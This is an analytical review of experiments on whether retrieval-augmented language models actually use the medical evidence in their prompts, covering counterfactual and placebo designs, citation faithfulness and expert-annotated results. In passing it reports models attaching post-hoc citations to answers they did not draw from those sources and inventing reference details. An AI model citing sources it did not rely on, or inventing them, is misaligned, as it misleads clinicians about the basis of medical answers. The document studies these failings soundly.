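# Do retrieval-augmented language models use the medical evidence they are given? Experiments and measurement methods

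## How retrieval-augmented medical answers are made, and what counts as using evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Before the model answers, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives as input. In medicine, the documents are usually research abstracts, textbook passages or clinical guidelines, and the answer usually cites them. Developers use RAG because models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and because medicine keeps changing after a model's training ends. Clinicians already use commercial tools of this kind.

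A correct answer with a fitting citation may not have come from the cited paper, although a doctor reading it will assume that it did. If the model learned the answer in training, it would have written the same thing with a different paper in the prompt, or with none. An experiment is needed to tell whether the model used the paper.

### From question to cited answer

A RAG system searches a collection of texts called a corpus. Most medical systems draw on PubMed, a database of more than 36 million biomedical articles. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the 23.9 million PubMed records that had a valid title and abstract, along with 18 textbooks, Wikipedia, and 9,330 articles from StatPearls, a point-of-care reference for clinicians. They cut the longer texts into snippets, of at most 1,000 characters for the textbooks, so that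 a search returns a paragraph rather than a chapter. *MRAG* (2026) also uses the open web as a corpus, which offers newer material of less certain quality.

There are two main kinds of retriever. A lexical retriever such as BM25 scores each document by the words it shares with the question, so a search for "heart attack" can miss a paper that uses only "myocardial infarction". A dense retriever converts the question and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it finds similar meanings expressed in different words. MedCPT, a dense retriever for biomedicine, was trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed's search logs.

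Many systems run both kinds and merge the rankings. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) uses reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for being at rank *r* in a list and adds up its points from the two lists. A passage ranked second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, slightly more than a passage ranked first in one and fourth in the other (1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320). Some pipelines also rewrite the question before the search and re-score the top results with a slower model that reads the question and passage together. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) got its best results on exam questions from dense retrieval with both additions.

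The system then pastes the top passages into the prompt above the question. Xiong and colleagues used 32 snippets by default. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used five passages, each with a number and a source label, and opened their prompt with the instruction "Use the following retrieved passages to help answer the question." Xiong and colleagues introduced their snippets as "the relevant documents", although nobody had checked their relevance and the search may have returned nothing relevant.

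*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes different ways that systems add citations. In some systems, the model writes its answer and a later search finds documents that fit it. Such a citation cannot reflect how the answer arose, even if the model had other documents in its prompt while it wrote. In other systems, the model writes the citations itself, as part of an answer based on the passages in its prompt. These citations may reflect real reliance on a passage, but the method does not guarantee it.

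### What the model brings with it

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without any document in the prompt. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure parametric knowledge in a closed-book condition, where they give the model no documents.

Parametric knowledge is hard to set aside in medicine because so much of the literature is public and was probably in the training text. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) gave commercial models only a paper's DOI, the string that identifies it online. The models did somewhat better than chance at predicting whether the cancer trial it reported had succeeded.

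Exam questions show the problem most clearly. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination, most of which describe a patient. Its usual test set has 1,273 questions with four options each. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, most of them about a single fact. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, no longer adds new models because performance has saturated, with a top score of 96.52%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models. The best score on MedQA was 94.7%, well above the human experts' 87%, but the best score on MedMCQA was 83.8%, below the experts' 90%. The saturation on MedQA therefore does not extend to medical exams in general.

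If a model scores 94.7% without documents, retrieval can add at most 5.3 points, so finding no gain from retrieval on such a test would reveal little about whether the model can use evidence. Removing the answer options leaves more room for improvement. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them on MedQA, MedMCQA and a third question set, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

Some of the high scores may also come from models having seen the questions before. When shown only the answer options, the two strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions, though they may have inferred some of these from distinctive options. For every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so memorised exam items do not account for most of the score. For a test of evidence use, it matters little whether a model learned the medicine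 or memorised the questions, because in both cases it already has an answer before it receives any passage.

*CLEAR* (2026) found that outside evidence helps most where the model's own knowledge is weak and can lower performance where that knowledge is strong. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026), retrieval lowered the scores of models with 70 billion or more parameters by 2.4% on average. The suggested reason is that these models had already learned the relevant medical knowledge. That would explain why retrieval adds nothing, but a loss needs some further cause, such as passages that distract the model from an answer it would otherwise have given.

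A model's parametric knowledge also goes out of date. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations in continuously revised guidelines and found a median survival of 739 days, though COVID-19 was an unusually fast-moving subject. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites an older review of 17 guidelines, which estimated that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) draws on 1,709 revisions to individual recommendations, including changes to doses, thresholds and patient eligibility. A model's training data can include both the old and the revised version of a recommendation. Retrieval is most useful in these cases, but they are also where the model's parametric knowledge is most likely to conflict with the retrieved evidence.

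### One question, four prompts

Suppose a researcher asks a model, "An adult in septic shock still has low blood pressure after intravenous fluids. Which drug should the team start first, norepinephrine or dopamine?" Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. The standard answer is norepinephrine. The researcher asks the question four times, changing only the evidence.

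- **No evidence.** The prompt contains the question alone. This is the closed-book condition.
- **Correct evidence.** The prompt adds a passage in which patients on norepinephrine had fewer disturbances of heart rhythm than patients on dopamine, with a recommendation to start norepinephrine. Because the researcher supplies the passage directly, a failed search cannot explain a wrong answer. Evidence supplied in this way is called oracle evidence.
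- **Placebo evidence.** The prompt adds an abstract of the same length and layout about wound dressings after knee surgery.
- **Counterfactual evidence.** The prompt adds the correct passage with the two drug names exchanged in the result and the recommendation, so that it now favours dopamine.

Windisch made counterfactual abstracts from real trials by reversing the sentences that gave the main result and leaving the background, design and patient population unchanged wherever the text still made sense. The small size of the edit matters because if the whole passage were different, a changed answer could be due to anything in it.

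The placebo is needed because adding a passage also lengthens the prompt and, in most systems, adds a new instruction, either of which could change the answer. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed 20 unrelated documents into the retrieved ones, accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and search method, often below the level without retrieval. Comparing "no evidence" with "correct evidence" therefore does not separate the effect of the passage's content from the effect of adding any passage.

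Five patterns of answers are worth telling apart.

| No evidence | Correct | Placebo | Counterfactual | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Norepinephrine | Dopamine | Dopamine | Utilisation: the content of the correct passage repaired an error |
| Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | Accidental agreement with the correct passage |
| Dopamine | Dopamine | Dopamine | Dopamine | Ignored evidence: the correct passage was present and changed nothing |
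| Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | Dopamine | Uncritical compliance: a false passage overturned a right answer |
| Dopamine | Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | Norepinephrine | An effect of having extra text, whatever its content |

A model that agrees with the passage by accident and one that follows it uncritically cannot be told apart until the last prompt. A benchmark that supplied only correct passages would give both models full marks, even though the second will recommend whatever drug the passage supports. Uncritical compliance still counts as using the evidence, since the content of the passage changed the answer.

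If a model still answers norepinephrine after receiving the counterfactual passage, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the passage at all, or it may have compared the passage with its parametric knowledge and rejected it. Allowing a third answer helps. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which gives models altered evidence from clinical trials, accepts "Uncertain", so a model can indicate doubt without picking a side.

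One question proves very little, because a guess between two options is right half the time and some models answer differently from run to run. Researchers therefore need to ask many questions and count how often each pattern appears.

### Four properties that come apart

An answer is correct if it is medically right. A citation is supported if the cited passage backs the statement it is attached to, and faithful if the model relied on that passage to produce the statement. Evidence utilisation is how much the content of the supplied evidence changes the answer. Each can hold without the other three, as the septic shock question shows.

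| What happens | Correct | Support | Faithfulness | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers norepinephrine from parametric knowledge and cites the abstract on knee surgery | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model answers dopamine from parametric knowledge and attaches an outdated passage that recommends dopamine | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model works from the correct passage, misreads it, answers dopamine and cites it; it would have answered dopamine anyway | No | No | Yes | No |
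| The counterfactual passage moves the model from norepinephrine to dopamine, but the model cites the abstract on knee surgery | No | No | No | Yes |

The outdated passage on dopamine is a case of post-rationalisation, in which the model produces a statement from parametric knowledge and then attaches a citation that fits. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that fact may have taken the answer from the document, or may have produced it from parametric knowledge and added the citation afterwards. The output is the same either way. Their formal definition of a faithful citation is stricter than the one in the table, because it requires the document both to support the statement and to have a causal effect on it. Scoring support and causal effect separately distinguishes a source the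 model misread from one it did not use.

Common measures of RAG systems miss utilisation for a similar reason. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with documents in the prompt. Without documents, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the final score alone doesn't show that the documents add 0.50 in one system and 0.10 in the other. Retrieval recall, the share of the needed passages that the search finds, doesn't measure what the model does with those passages.

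### Changed answers and hidden computation

The four prompts are an experiment, and they support a causal claim: with everything else fixed, a change in the passage changed the answer. The claim is behavioural. It concerns what goes into the model and what comes out, and Xia defines evidence utilisation in just this sense, without any claim about the hidden computation behind an individual answer. (Xia's protocol also estimates how much of the benefit of oracle evidence a model recovers from a realistic prompt.)

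The restraint is sensible. A model might switch to dopamine because it processed the comparison in the counterfactual passage, or because the word "dopamine" now appears next to "recommend", and its answer would be the same in both cases. A placebo that mentions both drugs without comparing them would test the second explanation, and further variants would test others, but each test only narrows the possible explanations using the model's answers, without examining its internal processing.

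An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Wallat and colleagues propose that, for a citation to be faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document must lead the model either to produce a different statement or to produce the same one from another source, such as its parametric knowledge. A model could take "norepinephrine" from the passage when it is present and fall back on parametric knowledge when it is not. The answers alone would then show no utilisation, even though the citation was faithful. To detect this, a researcher would have to examine the model's internal states while it generates the answer.

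### When following the evidence is a fault

High utilisation can lead to wrong answers when the retrieved evidence is wrong. With the counterfactual passage in the prompt, the model with the highest utilisation recommends dopamine. Real corpora contain retracted papers, superseded guidelines and plain errors, and *MedMeta* (2026) describes current models as often accepting faulty passages without checking them against parametric knowledge or noticing contradictions. *CLEAR* concludes that a model should not trust whatever the search returns just because it needs more information.

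A good system would follow sound evidence and resist bad evidence, but the two can look alike. A revised guideline and a falsified abstract both contradict what the model learned in training, so neither always trusting the passage nor always preferring parametric knowledge handles both correctly. To tell them apart, the system needs information beyond the conflict itself, such as the date, the issuing body, the study design, or agreement with other passages. A minimal counterfactual edit leaves most of those cues intact, so the edited passage is a severe test and perhaps sometimes an unfair one.

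Whether a model should follow a reversed abstract also depends on the task. Windisch asked models to judge from the text provided whether a trial had met its main goal, so the right answer to a reversed abstract was the reversed answer. If a model is asked which drug to give a patient in shock, following a reversed abstract could do harm.

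## Accuracy with and without retrieval across ten biomedical datasets

Most evaluations of medical RAG do not alter the retrieved evidence. Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without retrieval and compare the scores. This comparison is easy to run and measures what developers care about, but results have ranged from large gains to losses, and neither a gain nor a loss shows whether the model used what it retrieved.

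### The gains of 2024

Xiong and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of this kind. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 7,663 questions from five datasets. They used their toolkit, MedRAG, to test 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and model, and prompted the models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option (chain-of-thought prompting). Retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18%.

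That figure is the relative gain for GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy rose from 60.69% to 71.57%, or 10.9 percentage points. Most of the rise came from two datasets about research findings. GPT-3.5 went from 36.0% to 67.4% on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions derived from PubMed abstracts, and from 74.3% to 90.3% on yes/no questions from BioASQ, which biomedical experts write and answer from the PubMed literature. It gained between 1.6 and 2.8 points on each of the three exam sets (MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test). GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, gained 31.0 points on PubMedQA but lost between 1.2 and 3.2 points on each exam set.

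PubMedQA is unusually easy for a search system. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract that normally accompanies each question, but it was still in the PubMed corpus, and the search ranked it first for 79.6% of the questions. Few questions from a clinic match a single paper so closely.

The results by corpus do show that the content of the passages mattered. With the same retriever, GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% on PubMedQA with passages from PubMed, but only 30% to 31% with passages from textbooks, StatPearls or Wikipedia, less than it scored with no documents. These three corpora served as a rough placebo, since they added text in the same format but produced no gain. The difference between corpora therefore shows that GPT-3.5 used the PubMed abstracts, which the gain over its closed-book score would not have been enough to establish.

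### Smaller gains in 2026

In June 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues published a much less favourable comparison. They tested five open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on ten datasets, half with questions from the public and half with questions for professionals or students. They combined four retrieval methods with four corpora: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, posts from the question site Yahoo Answers, and doctors' replies to patients on HealthCareMagic.

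Seven of the datasets have open-ended questions. The main score for these was ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has *L* words, the answer has *n* and the reference has *m*, the score is usually calculated as 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), multiplied by 100.

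If the reference is the eight-word sentence "Give norepinephrine first because dopamine disturbs heart rhythm", an answer that swaps the two drugs still has six of the words in order and scores 2 × 6/(8 + 8), or 75%. The answer "Norepinephrine is the preferred initial drug" is correct but shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 2 × 1/(8 + 6), or 14%.

PubMed was the best corpus for every model on the open-ended questions. The table gives the averages with and without it.

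| Model | ROUGE-L, no retrieval | ROUGE-L, PubMed | Multiple choice, no retrieval (%) | Multiple choice, PubMed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.06 | 14.24 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.22 | 14.66 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.64 | 14.44 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.91 | 13.56 | 83.3 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.56 | 13.91 | 85.6 | 84.3 |

The largest average gain in ROUGE-L was 1.18 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and most of it came from one dataset. On 80 BioASQ questions that ask for a short summary, the model's score rose from 21.65 to 27.43. Its average gain over the other six datasets was 0.41 points.

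Even the gain of 1.18 is probably a best case. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the score for each corpus as an average over the retrieval conditions, but the published score for this model with PubMed is higher than all four methods' separate results, which run from 13.17 to 14.10. The mean of the four is 13.69, which makes the gain 0.63. The published figure may instead use the best method for each dataset. The multiple-choice results have a similar mismatch, so the losses there may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

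The losses in accuracy were largest on MedMCQA. With PubMed passages, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.9% and Mistral-7B's from 72.6% to 61.3%. The two largest models lost only 1.2 and 2.4 percentage points.

### Closed-book scores that are hard to explain

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 80.8% on MedMCQA without documents, which is remarkably high for its size. GPT-4 scored 69.9% on MedMCQA in MIRAGE, and the best of the fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 83.8%. The same Llama model scored 83.8% on MedQA. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* reports that a medically trained Llama model of the same size scored 55.5% on the same 1,273 questions, or 59.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. Sampling error can explain only two or three points of that gap.

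Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not explain how they determined from a model's text which option it had chosen. Their prompt for professional questions asks for "clinically detailed responses" but does not tell the model to name a letter, and the models could write up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words). A lenient rule, such as accepting the right option anywhere in the answer, would reward a model for discussing several options. The models may also have seen the questions in training, though that ought to have helped the other Llama model too.

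Two further results suggest that the form of the answers affected the scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.89% with one worked example in the prompt but 10.06% with ten. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the answers were probably impossible to score rather than medically wrong. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.7% on MedQA with passages from Yahoo Answers but 81.1% with passages from medical textbooks, although forum posts are unlikely to contain more of what a licensing exam tests.

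If the layout of an answer affects its score, a fall from 80.8% to 75.9% could mean that the passages changed how the model wrote its answers but had little effect on their medical content. The drops in multiple-choice accuracy are therefore weak evidence that retrieval made the models worse at answering medical questions.

### Is weak use of evidence the bottleneck?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use retrieved evidence. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that their experiments "do not directly measure evidence utilization or grounding". This caution is justified because a small gain in accuracy from retrieval can have several other causes.

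The passages may have been poor. Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025), in *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, also found that four open models did better without retrieval. But on average only 15% of the top five passages were relevant, or less than one per question. Even a model that used relevant text perfectly would gain little from such a search. Better passages can change the result. Kim (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, reports that filtering the evidence and rewriting the queries improved performance on MedMCQA by up to 12%.

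The number of passages may also matter. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could score lower on exam questions with eight or fewer passages than with no retrieval, and that its scores then rose as they added more, up to 32. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used five passages. On a subset of their questions, Llama-3.1-8B did best with five, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more.

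The models may also have known the answers, or been able to work them out. In *A Systematic Study*, retrieval added 4.95 points when the Llama model answered immediately, but only 0.63 points when it reasoned first. Reasoning alone already produced most of the improvement that retrieval could offer.

The open-ended questions are scored with ROUGE-L, which is a serious problem. Without retrieval, Mistral-7B has a higher average ROUGE-L score than Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size that beats it by ten points on multiple choice. Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B adds 1.16 points, and giving the smaller model PubMed passages adds 1.18. On this measure, the results don't support the argument by Nourbakhsh and colleagues that the choice of model matters far more than retrieval. Since a ninefold increase in parameters barely changes ROUGE-L, a gain of 1.18 can't be dismissed as small.

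The metric may not suit MeQSum, a dataset designed for summarising questions rather than answering them. It pairs consumers' questions with summaries by medical experts. If those summaries served as the reference answers, even an excellent answer would share few words with them, which would explain why every model scored between 5 and 7.

The gain on BioASQ is ambiguous for the opposite reason. Its reference answers draw on PubMed, so a model that copies phrases from PubMed abstracts will match more of their wording whether or not its answer is more correct. Copying counts as using the evidence, but it may not have made the answers more medically accurate.

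Nourbakhsh and colleagues have better evidence from a smaller test. They chose 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that all four retrieval methods had found enough information to answer. Without documents, the five models scored between 38% and 46%, which left plenty of room to improve. With BM25 passages, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% to 66% and Llama-3.1-8B from 41% to 58%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41% to 38% and Qwen2.5-72B from 38% to 35%.

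Neither prior knowledge nor ROUGE-L can explain the Qwen results. Unless the judge was too generous in rating the passages, the two Qwen models failed to use information they were given. The Llama models did use it, as GPT-3.5 had in 2024. The test covered only 100 questions and one prompt, so it points to a weakness in some models with that prompt rather than a general bottleneck in biomedical RAG.

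### What a net change can hide

An accuracy score also does not show which answers changed. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 questions twice, first without passages and then with them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 59 | 42 |
| Wrong, then right with passages | 2 | 19 |
| Right, then wrong with passages | 1 | 18 |
| Wrong both times | 38 | 21 |
| **Accuracy without passages** | **60%** | **60%** |
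| **Accuracy with passages** | **61%** | **61%** |

Models A and B look identical if only their accuracies with and without retrieval are reported. The passages barely change Model A's answers, but they change whether Model B is right or wrong on 37 questions. In 18 of those, a right answer becomes wrong, and preventing these errors would bring Model B's accuracy with retrieval to 79%.

Retrieval also seems to have corrected and spoiled many answers in *A Systematic Study*, with a net effect close to zero. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores questions whose result stayed the same and compares the number of corrected answers (*b*) with the number of spoiled ones (*c*). Its statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). With chain-of-thought prompting, retrieval raised accuracy by 0.63 points, a net gain of eight answers out of 1,273 (p = 0.684). That p-value corresponds to a statistic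 of about 0.166, so *b* + *c* should be about 64/0.166, or roughly 385. If the researchers applied the usual correction for small counts, the total is closer to 300. Either way, retrieval spoiled at least 140 answers and corrected slightly more.

By the same calculation, retrieval corrected roughly 180 immediate answers and spoiled roughly 115 that the model had got right by itself, even though this was the condition in which retrieval helped significantly.

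These counts come closer to measuring utilisation than the change in accuracy does, but without a placebo condition they include answers that any added text would have changed. They also miss changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Rescues and distractions in claim verification

*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tests systems on 1,752 health claims from five sources. For each claim, a system must decide whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or does not address it. Deka and Singh directly counted rescues, where a system is wrong from the claim alone but right with PubMed abstracts, and distractions, where it is right from the claim alone but wrong with the abstracts.

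These counts are for three classifiers, smaller language models that give each verdict a probability and write no text. Retrieval changed 13.5% to 15.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and about 28% from right to wrong. More than 40% of the verdicts therefore switched, and accuracy fell by 12 to 15 points. The balance between corrections and new errors depended heavily on where the claims came from.

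| Source of claims | Rescued (%) | Distracted (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 29.4 | 6.1 | +23.3 |
| SciFact | 20.9 | 10.9 | +10.0 |
| HealthVer | 15.9 | 27.7 | −11.8 |
| HealthFC | 21.5 | 39.3 | −17.8 |
| PUBHEALTH | 11.3 | 31.0 | −19.7 |

PubMedQA and SciFact contain claims about scientific findings, which PubMed abstracts are likely to address. PUBHEALTH includes news and misinformation, which may need to be checked against a news report or policy document. In those cases, a PubMed abstract on a related topic is authoritative but doesn't help verify the claim.

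Deka and Singh also measured how much of the benefit of the reference evidence retrieval recovered. For each claim, they recorded the probability that a classifier gave to the correct verdict from the claim alone (*C*), with retrieved abstracts (*R*) and with the dataset's own reference evidence (*G*). The recovered share is (*R* − *C*)/(*G* − *C*). If the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, retrieval has recovered 0.1 of a possible 0.5, or 20%. They limited each share to between −1 and 1 and averaged over the claims for which the reference evidence helped. The average was 0.68 for PubMedQA and −0.38 for PUBHEALTH, where the retrieved abstracts tended to move the classifiers away from the correct verdict.

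Large language models that gave only a verdict showed the same contrast between reference and retrieved evidence. Their macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three verdicts equal weight, was 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence. The models could therefore use evidence, although the first two scores alone would have suggested that they could not. Deka and Singh conclude that the weak points are retrieval and the match between corpus and claim. Nourbakhsh and colleagues inferred nearly the opposite from an equally small gain.

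The score of 0.648 may overstate how well the models use evidence. For some claims the reference evidence is a fact-checker's explanation, which can come close to stating the verdict, and a research abstract is harder to interpret. Still, the score rose too much for the models to be ignoring what is in the prompt.

A model can be using the evidence even when its change of answer is counted as a distraction. One claim was that a "Deep State" plot caused a congressional train crash. Without documents, the model Qwen3.6-27B correctly judged the claim contradicted. With PubMed abstracts, it switched to "unaddressed", and the change counted against retrieval. But biomedical abstracts are unlikely to cover a train crash. If the model was judging the claim by the abstracts, "unaddressed" described them accurately, and its score fell because it used the evidence.

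## Medical experts trace evidence from retrieval to answer

When retrieval adds little to accuracy, the search may have failed, the model may not have used good passages, or it may have been able to answer without them. To separate these causes, Kim and colleagues had eighteen medical experts check what the search returned, which passages the model cited, and which parts of the answer were correct.

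The test used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 practice questions for the United States licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question once with retrieval and once without, which gave 800 responses. For each question, the MedCPT retriever supplied 16 passages from PubMed, StatPearls, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines. Of the 18 experts, nine judged the passages and citations, and the other nine, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged the answers.

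### Must-have statements

An expert needs to know what a good answer contains to decide whether a passage is relevant. Kim and colleagues therefore divided each reference answer into single facts and identified those a complete answer must include, which they call must-have statements. In one of their examples, a patient asks what a "non reactive" result on a hepatitis A IgM test means. The must-have statements are that IgM is a type of antibody against the virus, that the test found none, and that the patient therefore has no current or recent infection. They classify how long the antibodies stay detectable as "nice-to-have".

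The experts compared every passage with every must-have statement and recorded whether the passage supported the statement fully, partly or not at all. For example, a passage that gives Lexapro as a brand name of escitalopram only partly supports the statement that the brand names are Lexapro and Cipralex. A passage on the right topic may support none of the statements. The experts used the same scale to check which must-have statements appeared in the model's answer, so they could follow a single fact from the retrieved passages to the answer.

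For the patients' questions, the must-have statements came with the dataset. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from published explanations. Since GPT-4o was also one of the two models under test, its lists may be biased towards facts it tends to mention.

### One question about ibuprofen

One question was "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" Advil is a brand of ibuprofen. Suppose one must-have statement is that adults should take the lowest dose that works.

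**Did the search find the information?** The search returned several studies that used 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults. Some were bioequivalence studies, which test whether two products deliver the same amount of a drug. The studies concern the right drug, but a study that gives everyone 400 mg cannot show that 400 mg is the safest amount. An expert would record that the results do not support the must-have statement.

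The expert checks whether the model cited the right passages. The expert counts an irrelevant citation if the answer cites one of these studies, and a missed citation if another of the 16 passages recommends the lowest effective dose but the answer does not cite it.

**Was the answer factual and complete?** With retrieval, GPT-4o answered that 400 mg is the safest dose. Kim and colleagues call this an overstatement and think the repeated mentions of 400 mg probably caused it. If the answer left out the advice on the lowest effective dose, it was also incomplete.

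### Results at each stage

The search performed badly. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, only 21.7% of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. The 16 passages together supported 40.0% of the must-have statements for patients' questions and 25.6% for exam questions. The exam figure is probably lower because exam questions contain long case histories, whose details can hide the point to search for. The search can also fail on short questions. For "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", it returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B described her in its answer.

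The experts then checked the references in each answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Relevant retrieved passages cited | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant retrieved passages cited | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Share of references from outside the retrieved passages | 10.2% | 37.8% |
| Share of those outside references that were unverifiable | 13.3% | 77.2% |

The prompt allowed outside references, but many of Llama's had invented titles, authors or journals. When the models cited retrieved passages, 41.2% of GPT-4o's citations and 43.0% of Llama's were to relevant passages. Citing passages at random would give about 22%, so both models selected for relevance, though not very well.

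GPT-4o cited 48.6% of the relevant passages and Llama 27.5%. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use the available evidence, but the figures don't establish that. If three passages support the same fact, an answer needs to cite only one. A model can also use a passage without citing it.

Finally, the experts compared the answers with and without retrieval.

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
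|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Individual statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that covered every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

All the changes are losses, but most are small. In the largest, GPT-4o's share of error-free answers fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, a net loss of 12 answers out of 200. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 12 is significant at the 5% level only if no more than 37 answers changed in total, counting both improvements and declines. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so a few would have changed even with an identical prompt. The results are good evidence that this form of retrieval did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

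A revision from December 2026 hardly changes these figures. It reports 80,482 expert annotations instead of 80,502, a 21.8% share of relevant passages, and a maximum loss of 5.3 points in coverage of must-have statements.

### Did it matter which passages the models cited?

GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage, 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one, and 96.4% when it cited an outside reference. These similar rates are consistent with GPT-4o writing mostly from parametric knowledge.

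The corresponding figures for Llama were 93.8%, 85.5% and 85.0%. The relevant passages may have helped Llama, but common conditions are probably both easier to search for and better covered in a model's training, which would produce the same pattern even if the passages did not help.

The results for must-have statements have a better control, because the experts also checked whether the same statements appeared in the answers without retrieval.

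| Must-have statements covered (%) | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage the model cited | 68.2 | 71.7 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| Supported only by passages it did not cite | 65.3 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 56.0 |
| Not supported by any passage | 64.2 | 62.1 | 51.3 | 44.8 |

Coverage rose only for statements supported by a cited passage, and Kim and colleagues conclude that models need to select evidence better. However, this grouping depends on which passages the finished answer cites, and a model is more likely to cite a passage supporting a fact if its answer mentions that fact. Some of the difference between the top two rows would therefore appear even if the passages had no effect.

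The bottom row avoids this problem because only the search determines which statements it contains. Both models covered fewer of these statements with retrieval, and Llama's coverage fell by 6.5 points. Unhelpful passages seem to have led the models to leave out facts they would otherwise have included.

Much of the agreement in the top row could also be accidental. GPT-4o covered 68.2% of these statements without retrieval and 71.7% with it, so at least 39.9% must have appeared in both answers (68.2 + 71.7 − 100). That is more than half of the statements it covered with retrieval. In all these cases, the answer with retrieval contained the fact and cited a passage that supported it, but GPT-4o had also stated the fact with no passage in the prompt.

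Some errors are better evidence that a model used the retrieved text. Without retrieval, GPT-4o judged 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal, but with retrieval it judged the same level abnormal. The search had returned a text with an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not apply to the patient in the question. The new answer is consistent with that limit, so the text is the most likely cause of the change, although a single pair of answers can't rule out chance.

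### Filtering passages and rewriting queries

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search in two ways. The first was query rewriting, in which the model answers the question step by step and the system searches with that answer instead of the original question. The second was a filter that removes passages it classifies as irrelevant. The filter is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the experts' judgements of 3,200 passages.

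After training, the filter kept 65.7% of relevant passages, up from 56.6%, but still discarded about a third. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) attributes 19.7% of another system's errors on MedQA to a filtering step that removed relevant pages.

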